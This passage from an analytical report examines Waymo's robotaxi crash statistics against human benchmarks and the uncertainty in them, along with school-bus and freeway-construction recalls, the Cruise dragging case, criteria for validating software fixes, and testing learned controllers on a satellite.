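After 56.7 million miles, there was enough data to compare individual types of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) sorted crashes into eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than the human benchmarks. Serious-injury crashes overall were 85% less frequent.

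Waymo now updates the hub every few months. The newest release, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, covers driving through June. It gives 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than the benchmark, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. The last two figures have barely moved since December 2025, but the first has risen from 92%. The counts behind the percentages, which anyone can recover from the published figures, explain the rise:

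| Data through | Rider-only miles | Fewer serious crashes than expected | Reduction | Implied count, Waymo | Implied count, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 35 | 92% | 3 | 38 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 47 | 94% | 3 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 55 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

Waymo's count of serious crashes stayed at three over those six months, while the number expected of human drivers rose by 20. This is good evidence that the low rate has lasted, but it doesn't show that the cars became safer during that time. The count may still change, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after reading the police report, and lists it as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication.

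The benefit varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65. Crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 compared with 169, and they make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Better software in Waymo's cars has a limited ability to prevent inattentive drivers from hitting them from behind.

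### Serious injuries and deaths

The serious-injury figures are a good example of how much certainty a small count allows. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected and a reduction of 94.82%. If E is the expected number, then

0.9482 × E = 55, so E ≈ 58,

and the observed number is 58 − 55 = 3. The city figures agree: they fit two serious crashes in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere.

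Chance alone could make a count of three somewhat higher or lower than the long-run average. The 95% Poisson interval for that average runs from 0.62, where three or more crashes would have a probability of only 2.5%, to 8.77, where three or fewer would. Dividing by the expected number gives

0.62 / 58 ≈ 1% and 8.77 / 58 ≈ 15%.

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is therefore between 1% and 15% of the benchmark. This range treats the benchmark as exact, but even at the upper end, the benchmark would have to be about 6.6 times too high for human drivers to be as safe as Waymo's cars.

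Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths and says it has not yet driven enough miles for one. A rough comparison is possible using *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The study counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in four of Waymo's urban areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

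At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's rider-only cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). The hub's count of three serious-injury crashes includes fatal ones, so there was at most one more fatal crash.

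| Outcome | Waymo | Expected | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 5% | 1% to 15% |
| Death, if two crashes | 2 | 6.0 | 33% | 4% to 121% |
| Death, if three crashes | 3 | 6.0 | 50% | 10% to 147% |

The data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in deaths to a small increase. The expected number of deaths is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, and crashes on slow roads kill fewer people. If the expected number for Waymo's streets were three instead of six, two deaths would be almost no evidence either way.

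More driving will narrow the interval. If Waymo's cars had three fatal crashes in about 410 million miles, compared with the nine the benchmark predicts, the interval would just exclude a fatal-crash rate equal to that of human drivers. At the present pace, the cars will reach that distance in the spring of 2027.

### How much depends on the benchmark

NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises its injury benchmark by almost half to account for these. Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 74%. A national estimate may not fit every city, but Waymo's rate is below the benchmark even without the correction. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate how often human drivers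 crash.

Geography makes a much bigger difference, above all in San Francisco:

| Injury crashes in San Francisco | Waymo's hub | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area for the human benchmark | Local data, weighted by where Waymo drives | Whole urban area, including Oakland |
| Correction for unreported crashes | Yes | No |
| Human rate per million miles | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 0.31 |
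| Reduction | 90% | 76% |

One human benchmark is more than five times the other. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo's weighting is the better match in principle, because its cars spent much of the period in the dense city rather than the suburbs across the bay. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower benchmark.

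The weighted benchmark also changes with where the service operates. In an earlier copy of Waymo's hub, it was 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo has since merged its separate Bay Area zones, and the additional driving was probably on quieter streets. A city's percentage can therefore change even if the cars drive as before.

All these benchmarks describe the average driver, not the competent and careful driver described in the European approval rules. Waymo defends the choice because its research is meant to measure how the service changes the present level of safety. It also points out that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate and caution that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers doesn't by itself make a system "safe".

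### Evidence from outside Waymo

Teoh and colleagues accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the automated cars' figures instead of adjusting the human figures. After discarding duplicates and irrelevant cases, they read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes.

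Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. By city, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo had driven only 0.56 million miles there and had two crashes.

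Results for some smaller categories are still uncertain. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. The hub's later figure of 86% fewer cyclist injuries is compatible with that result and is based on far more miles.

Judging whether a crash is reportable is subjective, but the study's data offer a way to test that judgement. Police were involved in about 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged too minor to report. Counting every crash with police involvement, instead of those that seemed reportable, would raise the number of cases by 13%, from 159 to about 180, which would barely change the 68% reduction.

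Teoh and colleagues' analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions of its crashes. Two of the three authors had also worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Jang's results are a reason to treat company descriptions with care. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that an automated car had struck the other party, but a language model that read the companies' descriptions recognised this in only seven. Teoh and colleagues used such descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other, so their finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than people do may be somewhat too favourable.

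Jang avoided that problem by using the recorded contact points. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, automated cars from all companies struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by automated cars could partly explain the difference, since it would make other drivers hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

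Insurance claims depend less on how a company describes its crashes, because they start with a person who wants compensation. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and from Waymo examined third-party claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Jang (2026) recounts in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that there were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, which were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with human drivers of recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This comparison is harder than the hub's and suggests that newer, better-equipped cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

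There were only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate, so the 95% interval for the reduction is wide, from 71% to 99%. Waymo staff co-wrote this study too. The agreement between police data, insurance data and two ways of handling unreported crashes is stronger evidence than any one of these studies, although all of them depend on Waymo's mileage.

### One average for many software versions

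The hub pools data from all the software and hardware versions that Waymo has used in rider-only service, although each release is strictly a new system. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that most of the miles are recent. Its cars drove 37% of their total miles in the first half of 2026 alone.

Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect of the service so far, but it is a poor way to detect new problems. If a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month, it would add about 11 crashes over roughly 17 million miles. The total would rise from 183 to about 194, and the cumulative reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo would have to detect the problem through internal monitoring, because an outsider would not notice it from the headline figure.

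Jang's insurance paper estimates crash rates separately for different versions of Waymo's system. Based on 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, most of them minor, it estimates that the most widely used version has about 14 times as many crashes per mile as its predecessor. A difference that large is hard to believe. Waymo publishes mileage by city but not by version, so the paper's model had to divide the miles between versions, and the estimate probably reflects that division more than how the cars drove.

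### New cities, freeways and snow

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has driven its first mile in a new city. Jang's paper approaches this through credibility, the actuaries' term for how much weight a city's own record deserves compared with the average of all cities. In Austin, for example, Jang calculated 10.15 crashes per million miles and an average of 5.59 across four cities. Austin's record was short, so it received a weight of only 0.115:

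0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 ≈ 6.1 crashes per million miles.

Even Phoenix, with the most driving, received a weight of only 0.46.

The city rates are doubtful. Jang split the miles among the cities according to their shares of all driving up to December 2025, which gave Austin 6% and Phoenix 40%, but Waymo's service was growing much faster in Austin. Waymo's figures through March 2026 imply that Austin had about 11% of the four cities' driving in the first quarter, and Phoenix 27%. With those shares, Austin's rate falls to about 5.6 and Phoenix's rises from 2.9 to about 4.3, so the cities differ less than the paper suggests.

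For a city with no record at all, the model borrows from cities with similar roads, population density and past crashes. Boston resembles San Francisco, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The predictions are very uncertain:

| City | Median prediction, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

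The upper end of Miami's interval is 250 times the lower end. All three medians are well below the rate in every city where Waymo already drives, probably because the model weights rarely used software as heavily as the version in most of the cars. The widths of the intervals are therefore more informative than the medians, and the intervals soon narrow with local driving. A first million miles in Miami without a crash would lower the median there to 0.30, while three crashes over the same distance would raise it to 2.13.

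Jang also tested whether similarity between cities helps prediction, by hiding each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Assuming the same crash rate in every city gave very poor predictions. Allowing the rate to differ between cities improved them greatly, but accounting for similarity did not improve them further. In simulations, this kind of test needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of showing that the learned measure of similarity beats a simpler one. Crash data from four or five cities cannot yet show which existing city is the best guide to a new one.

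Waymo added Atlanta to its analysis in its June 2026 release, in which the University of Michigan researcher Carol Flannagan said that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's injury crashes in Atlanta were 87% below the benchmark and its airbag crashes 92% below. It had no serious-injury crashes there in 8.6 million miles, but only about 1.9 would be expected at the benchmark rate, and human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The Atlanta results therefore support the claim that the reduction in ordinary injury crashes carries over to a new city, but they add little evidence about serious-injury crashes.

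All five areas are warm American cities with little snow. Good results in Atlanta don't show how the cars would perform in a Boston winter, when snow hides lane markings, piles up at the roadside and lengthens braking distances. The human benchmark also includes hardly any driving in snow, so the comparison is fair for these cities but can't be extended to colder ones.

The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still too limited to compare. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates. Most of Waymo's advantage comes from intersections, which freeways do not have, and a stopped car is much more dangerous in 65 mph traffic. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

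### What critics find missing

Quartz reported in July 2026 that critics object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are too rare for firm conclusions, and that too much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Because of the first limitation, the results may not apply to other roads. Deaths are still too rare for firm conclusions, but serious injuries no longer are, and the interval for Waymo's serious-injury rate lies far below the human rate.

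Waymo responds to concerns about independence by saying that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data. The files identify each crash in the federal database and give the mileage by small geographic area, and Waymo (2025) keeps a log of changes in data and methods. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation and dispute the choice of benchmark, but they cannot check the mileage itself in the same way. An error in the mileage would change every crash rate, though the mileage would have to be several times too high to erase the reductions.

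Another objection is that driverless cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. In the sample of Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car carried passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference. If Waymo's injury crashes increased by the ratio of 44 to 28, the hub's reduction would fall from 82% to roughly 72%.

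Waymo replies that the airbags in its cars open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is persuasive evidence that the cars have fewer violent collisions, and that empty seats account for only part of the reduction in injuries.

The hub does not assign fault, which Waymo calls a legal matter. Counting every crash is the safer choice for a company's own statistics because it removes the temptation to blame the other driver. But the totals are a poor measure of the software's own mistakes. In both fatal crashes described above, for example, someone else ran into Waymo's car. A separate count of crashes that the car caused would be more useful to an engineer looking for weaknesses in perception.

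The crash rates also include any benefit from remote staff, who give a car information when it meets a confusing situation. Waymo says an outside audit found that this help follows good industry practice. But the hub does not list the number of requests per mile, so outsiders cannot tell how the crash rate would change if the fleet grew faster than the remote staff.

A low crash rate per mile also does not guarantee fewer crashes in a city. Waymo argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. Its case is stronger for passengers who would otherwise have driven, since they would have to travel more than five times as far before they caused more injury crashes than before. But for passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, every mile in a robotaxi adds a small risk on the road. The result for a city depends on how many passengers of each kind there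 are.

### Other driverless operators

A fair comparison between companies requires public figures for both crashes and driverless miles. Such figures were once available in San Francisco for Waymo and for Cruise, which General Motors then owned. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the two companies with each other and with human Uber drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per million miles than the Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Cars under test with a safety operator crashed at about the same rate as the Uber drivers.

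Thus, of two driverless services in the same city, one had a lower crash rate than human drivers and the other had a higher one. A regulator cannot use Waymo's results as evidence that another company's cars are safe, even if both use similar sensors and neural networks. Cruise ended its driverless service in October 2023.

Crash rates for the remaining companies are mostly impossible to calculate. Amazon's Zoox and others file crash reports with NHTSA, but American rules do not require them to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that they release little or none. The study identified ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, which would be a much worse record than a human driver's over one million miles and a much better one over ten million.

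Simple counts from the federal database can mislead in other ways. Waymo reports its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise reported a remote one, so selecting only crashes with no operator from 2021 to 2024 gives 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is not a reliable guide to severity either. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did, because companies collect cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even after a minor collision.

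Jang's comparison of crash types needs no mileage data, so it covers every company. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a car turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. Even with Waymo excluded, automated cars struck another vehicle from behind only 14 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind, with an interval from 0 to 45. But the comparison doesn't measure crash rates, so a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix of crash types. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

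## What incidents and failed fixes reveal

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that ends without a collision, such as a robotaxi passing a school bus while children are getting off. Regulators, school districts and journalists investigate such events one at a time.

Incident investigations resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient's reaction to a drug. A good case report can prove that a hazard exists and explain its mechanism, but it can't establish the hazard's rate because nobody has counted the times the same situation ended well.

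### How the school-bus violations came to light

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Media coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

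Waymo's cars had also illegally passed school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district there began putting cameras on its 519 buses in 2024, as Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. After the Atlanta incident, the district searched the footage. No bus driver had reported anything, a district official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

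Atlanta's school district knew of six cases of Waymo cars ignoring stopped school buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A district without cameras might have found none, so the number of known cases is a minimum.

### The cause and the first fix

Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the problem. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), field monitoring flagged a first event on 22 September, and in October engineers investigated why cars were passing stopped school buses more often.

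The fault that sometimes made Waymo cars drive on while waiting for a school bus was traced to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

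The error was in how the software ranked two rules. The car had already detected the bus and begun to yield, so a better bus detector would not have prevented the incident. An out-of-distribution monitor would not have prevented it either, because stopped school buses are common on American streets.

On 30 October Waymo decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had driven roughly 18 million miles since the faulty release became widespread in mid-September. The filing mentions "successful validation" of the fix but describes no tests.

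Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished the repair. No car had to go to a workshop. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, had written to the company in November to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall.

The defect probably did not cause every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. The two school districts had recorded at least 20 violations by 11 November, so at least eight either led to no citation or, in Waymo's view, had another cause. Atlanta's count also starts in May, and any violation before the August release must have had a different cause, which the November fix was not designed to remove.

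### Violations after the fix

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the school district in writing that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November. Later cases are stronger evidence. Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

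In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that "another two or three violations" followed, and by mid-January the total had reached 24.

The parking-lot test was short and poorly matched to the defect. If each car made a run every four minutes, the session produced 120 runs. Even if all of them went perfectly, the violation rate could still be up to 2.5% per encounter under the zero-failure formula. The defect arose from the software's predictions about other road users, and a lot without ordinary traffic may never produce the prediction that makes a car move off.

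It is unclear from Austin's figures whether the November fix had any effect. The district counted five more violations between 20 November and mid-January, which included only about five weeks of classes because of the holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, about 7.5 would be expected, and five or fewer would occur by chance 24% of the time.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January violations had a different mechanism. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way. Three other cars then passed the bus.

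The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same.

The November fix makes a car stay where it is for a school bus with active signals. It probably gave no protection once a human assistant had told the car that the signals were inactive. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant got it wrong, and the investigation is still open.

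Remote assistants can become the main source of error as the software improves. Suppose a car is unsure about one stopped school bus in 100 and asks a remote assistant, and 2% of the time a wrong answer leads the car to pass the bus. The cars will then pass one bus in 5,000 because of these errors alone, however well they follow the rule about staying stopped. If the fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day, that averages one violation per five-day school week.

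A wrong "no" is also far more dangerous than a wrong "yes", because it sends the car past children rather than making it wait a little longer. Waymo could therefore require two assistants to agree before the car moves, though both might misread the same unclear video. It could also program the car to ignore a "no" while its sensors detect an extended stop arm.

### The recall query and the quiet months

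Violations continued into the spring. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (Talk 1370, 2026) reports that NTSB is also investigating one from 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

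NHTSA's total is not public, as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but the districts' figures suggest a minimum for it. If NHTSA counted the 20 or more violations that the districts had recorded by 11 November 2025, more than 20 others must have happened after the fix. Austin had announced at most ten of those by mid-January. The rest must have happened later or elsewhere, or met only NHTSA's definition, which includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load.

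NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true, because the November 2025 fix may have been inadequate and later changes may have worked. Austin's schools were in session for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If the cars had still been receiving even one citation a week, going that long without one would have been practically impossible. By the zero-failure formula, the rate was probably no higher than one citation in about seven weeks of classes.

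That is good evidence of an improvement in Austin, if the cameras and the police worked as before. It is weaker evidence about places without cameras, where a violation is unlikely to lead to a citation. Waymo could also have achieved the improvement by routing cars away from school buses, which would reduce exposure without correcting the behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after each change.

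### Why the crash rate hardly changes

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to provide that number for every vehicle in its fleet (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Without it, outsiders can make only rough comparisons with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars.

Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes of stopped buses a year, or about 190 per school week. Waymo's cars made 1.5 a week in autumn 2025, or about one in 130. They were more likely than the average driver to pass illegally unless they made up at least one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That seems unlikely for a fleet of about 3,000 cars spread over several metropolitan areas.

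Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). His statement included no figures.

Peña also cited Waymo's low rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians. That rate can be accurate, but it is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are around school buses. Suppose the fleet illegally passes 1,000 buses a year and one pass in 5,000 injures a child. One child would then be hurt every five years. The fleet has about 140 injury crashes a year at its present mileage, so the school-bus injuries would raise the total by about 0.14%, far too little to notice.

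The lack of collisions so far is not very reassuring either, because after 24 passes without one, the chance of a collision per pass could still be as high as 12%. The true figure is probably far lower, but the evidence for that is what we know about how the cars react to pedestrians, not the 24 passes.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old got out of the last of five cars queuing near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried into the road between her car and the one in front. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her near its right headlight, according to NTSB's preliminary findings, summarised in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). She had minor injuries.

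Companies must report crashes to NHTSA. The agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo reported that crash the same day and that NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. The first school-bus investigation, which involved no contact, was prompted by a video shown on television.

This crash does not by itself prove a defect, because the child came out from between two cars and an attentive human driver might have hit her too. Investigators can still ask whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a queue of parents dropping off children, even before it detected her. At a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph but only 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act.

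### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures led to two rounds of fixes. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

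Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise construction zones, or both. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

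On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions.

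The school-bus recall covers about 11 weeks of software, because one release introduced the fault. The construction-zone recall covers software going back to March 2022, although Waymo opened freeways to passengers only in November 2025. The weakness had probably existed for years before wider freeway service exposed it.

The recall filing lists 13 cars, but they entered construction zones on only three dates. The cars run identical software, so their errors are not independent in the way 13 human drivers' errors would be, and a single badly marked closure may produce a cluster. Statistically, this is closer to three events than 13. A cluster is still worse for the construction crew than a single error, and Waymo could limit it by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car goes wrong.

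When incursions cluster, a quiet period is also weaker evidence that a fix worked. The regulators' accounts include no incursions in the 19 weeks between 25 June and 5 November. Before that, incursions had occurred on three days in about six months of freeway service. Even if the June fix had changed nothing, there would have been about a one in eight chance of 19 weeks without an incursion.

A smaller recall covered Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As with the school buses, the car could detect the hazard and still drive on, so it would pass a test that scores only detection.

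### Cruise, October 2023

The most serious case of a wrong decision after detection involved Cruise. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after such collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

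Pulling over was a safety measure, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the software moved the car without establishing where the pedestrian was. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep the car stationary after crashes like this one. Its recall filing estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's driverless fleet had not driven that far, so more driving of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem in time. An engineer could have staged the crash with a dummy in an afternoon.

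The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. A California State Assembly document lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits. Cruise's concealment was itself a safety problem, because regulators cannot judge a fix if they don't know what happened.

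### How to judge a fix

NHTSA asked Waymo about tests, performance measures, design changes and monitoring. Those questions and the cases above suggest that a fix should be accepted only with evidence of each kind in this table.

| Evidence | What the developer has to show | Examples for the school-bus fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | The old software fails and the new software succeeds | Reconstructions of the Atlanta and Austin violations |
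| Variants | The fix works when details change and when the same hazard has another cause | Oncoming and side-street approaches; other cars passing the bus; hidden signals; a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| Regressions | Nothing that worked before has become unsafe | A fire engine behind a car that is waiting for a bus |
| Monitoring after release | The violation rate in service stays below a limit set in advance | A log of every stopped bus, checked against the buses' own cameras |

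Testers can easily forget to run the old software on the original scenario. If the old version also passes, the test has not reproduced the cause of the failure, so the new version's pass is not evidence that the fix works. A parking-lot test that uses only the updated software cannot rule this out.

Engineers can find variants by starting from the violation and listing every way it could happen. A car may pass a stopped bus because it did not detect the bus, misread the signals, gave another rule priority, or received bad advice. The November 2025 fix mainly addressed rule priority, and the January violation came from bad advice. Some variants should stay hidden from the developers, as with other test sets.

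Regression tests have to cover rules that seem unrelated to the change. Waymo's engineers altered how its cars predict other road users, and the cars began to pass school buses. Every later release therefore needs the school-bus tests, whatever its purpose. The fix can also cause regressions. Waymo had good reason to teach its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, and a car that never moves while a bus is loading might block an ambulance.

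Monitoring can work quickly in a large fleet. Suppose that cars wrongly pass one stopped bus in 200 before a fix, and that the highest acceptable rate after it is one in 2,000. By the zero-failure formula, engineers need about 6,000 encounters without a violation to show that the fix meets this limit. If the fleet meets 500 stopped buses each school day, that takes 12 school days. A fix that changed nothing would produce about five violations in the first two days. Cars do not always log their violations, so the count also needs an independent check, which the school district's cameras provided in Austin.

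Developers also have to decide what the cars may do while this evidence is missing. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during the morning and afternoon bus runs, about eight hours each school day, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend driving if there is proof that its software is breaking traffic law.

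Waymo could reasonably object to withdrawing every car for most of the working day, because its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses. That objection is much weaker against a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at those hours or, as Koopman suggests, putting safety drivers in the cars. Waymo did something similar on the freeways, where it kept testing with trained staff at the wheel.

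## Testing learned functions in orbit

A team testing a neural network in space usually has a single satellite, whereas a robotaxi company can check a fix within weeks because thousands of its cars run the same software. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a learned controller on the German satellite InnoCube, which the team could at first command only while it passed over a ground station, for about 12 minutes at most. Because nobody can replace a broken part in orbit, operators restrict what an experiment may do, which also limits what they can learn from it.

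Engineers often have no correct answer to compare with the network's output. They may have no independent measurement of where the satellite was pointing, and no second image of the cloud it photographed.

A mistake by a network that steers a satellite could leave it spinning or push it into another spacecraft, whereas a cloud detector's mistake loses an image. Flight experiments therefore restrict networks much more when they control motion than when they handle data.

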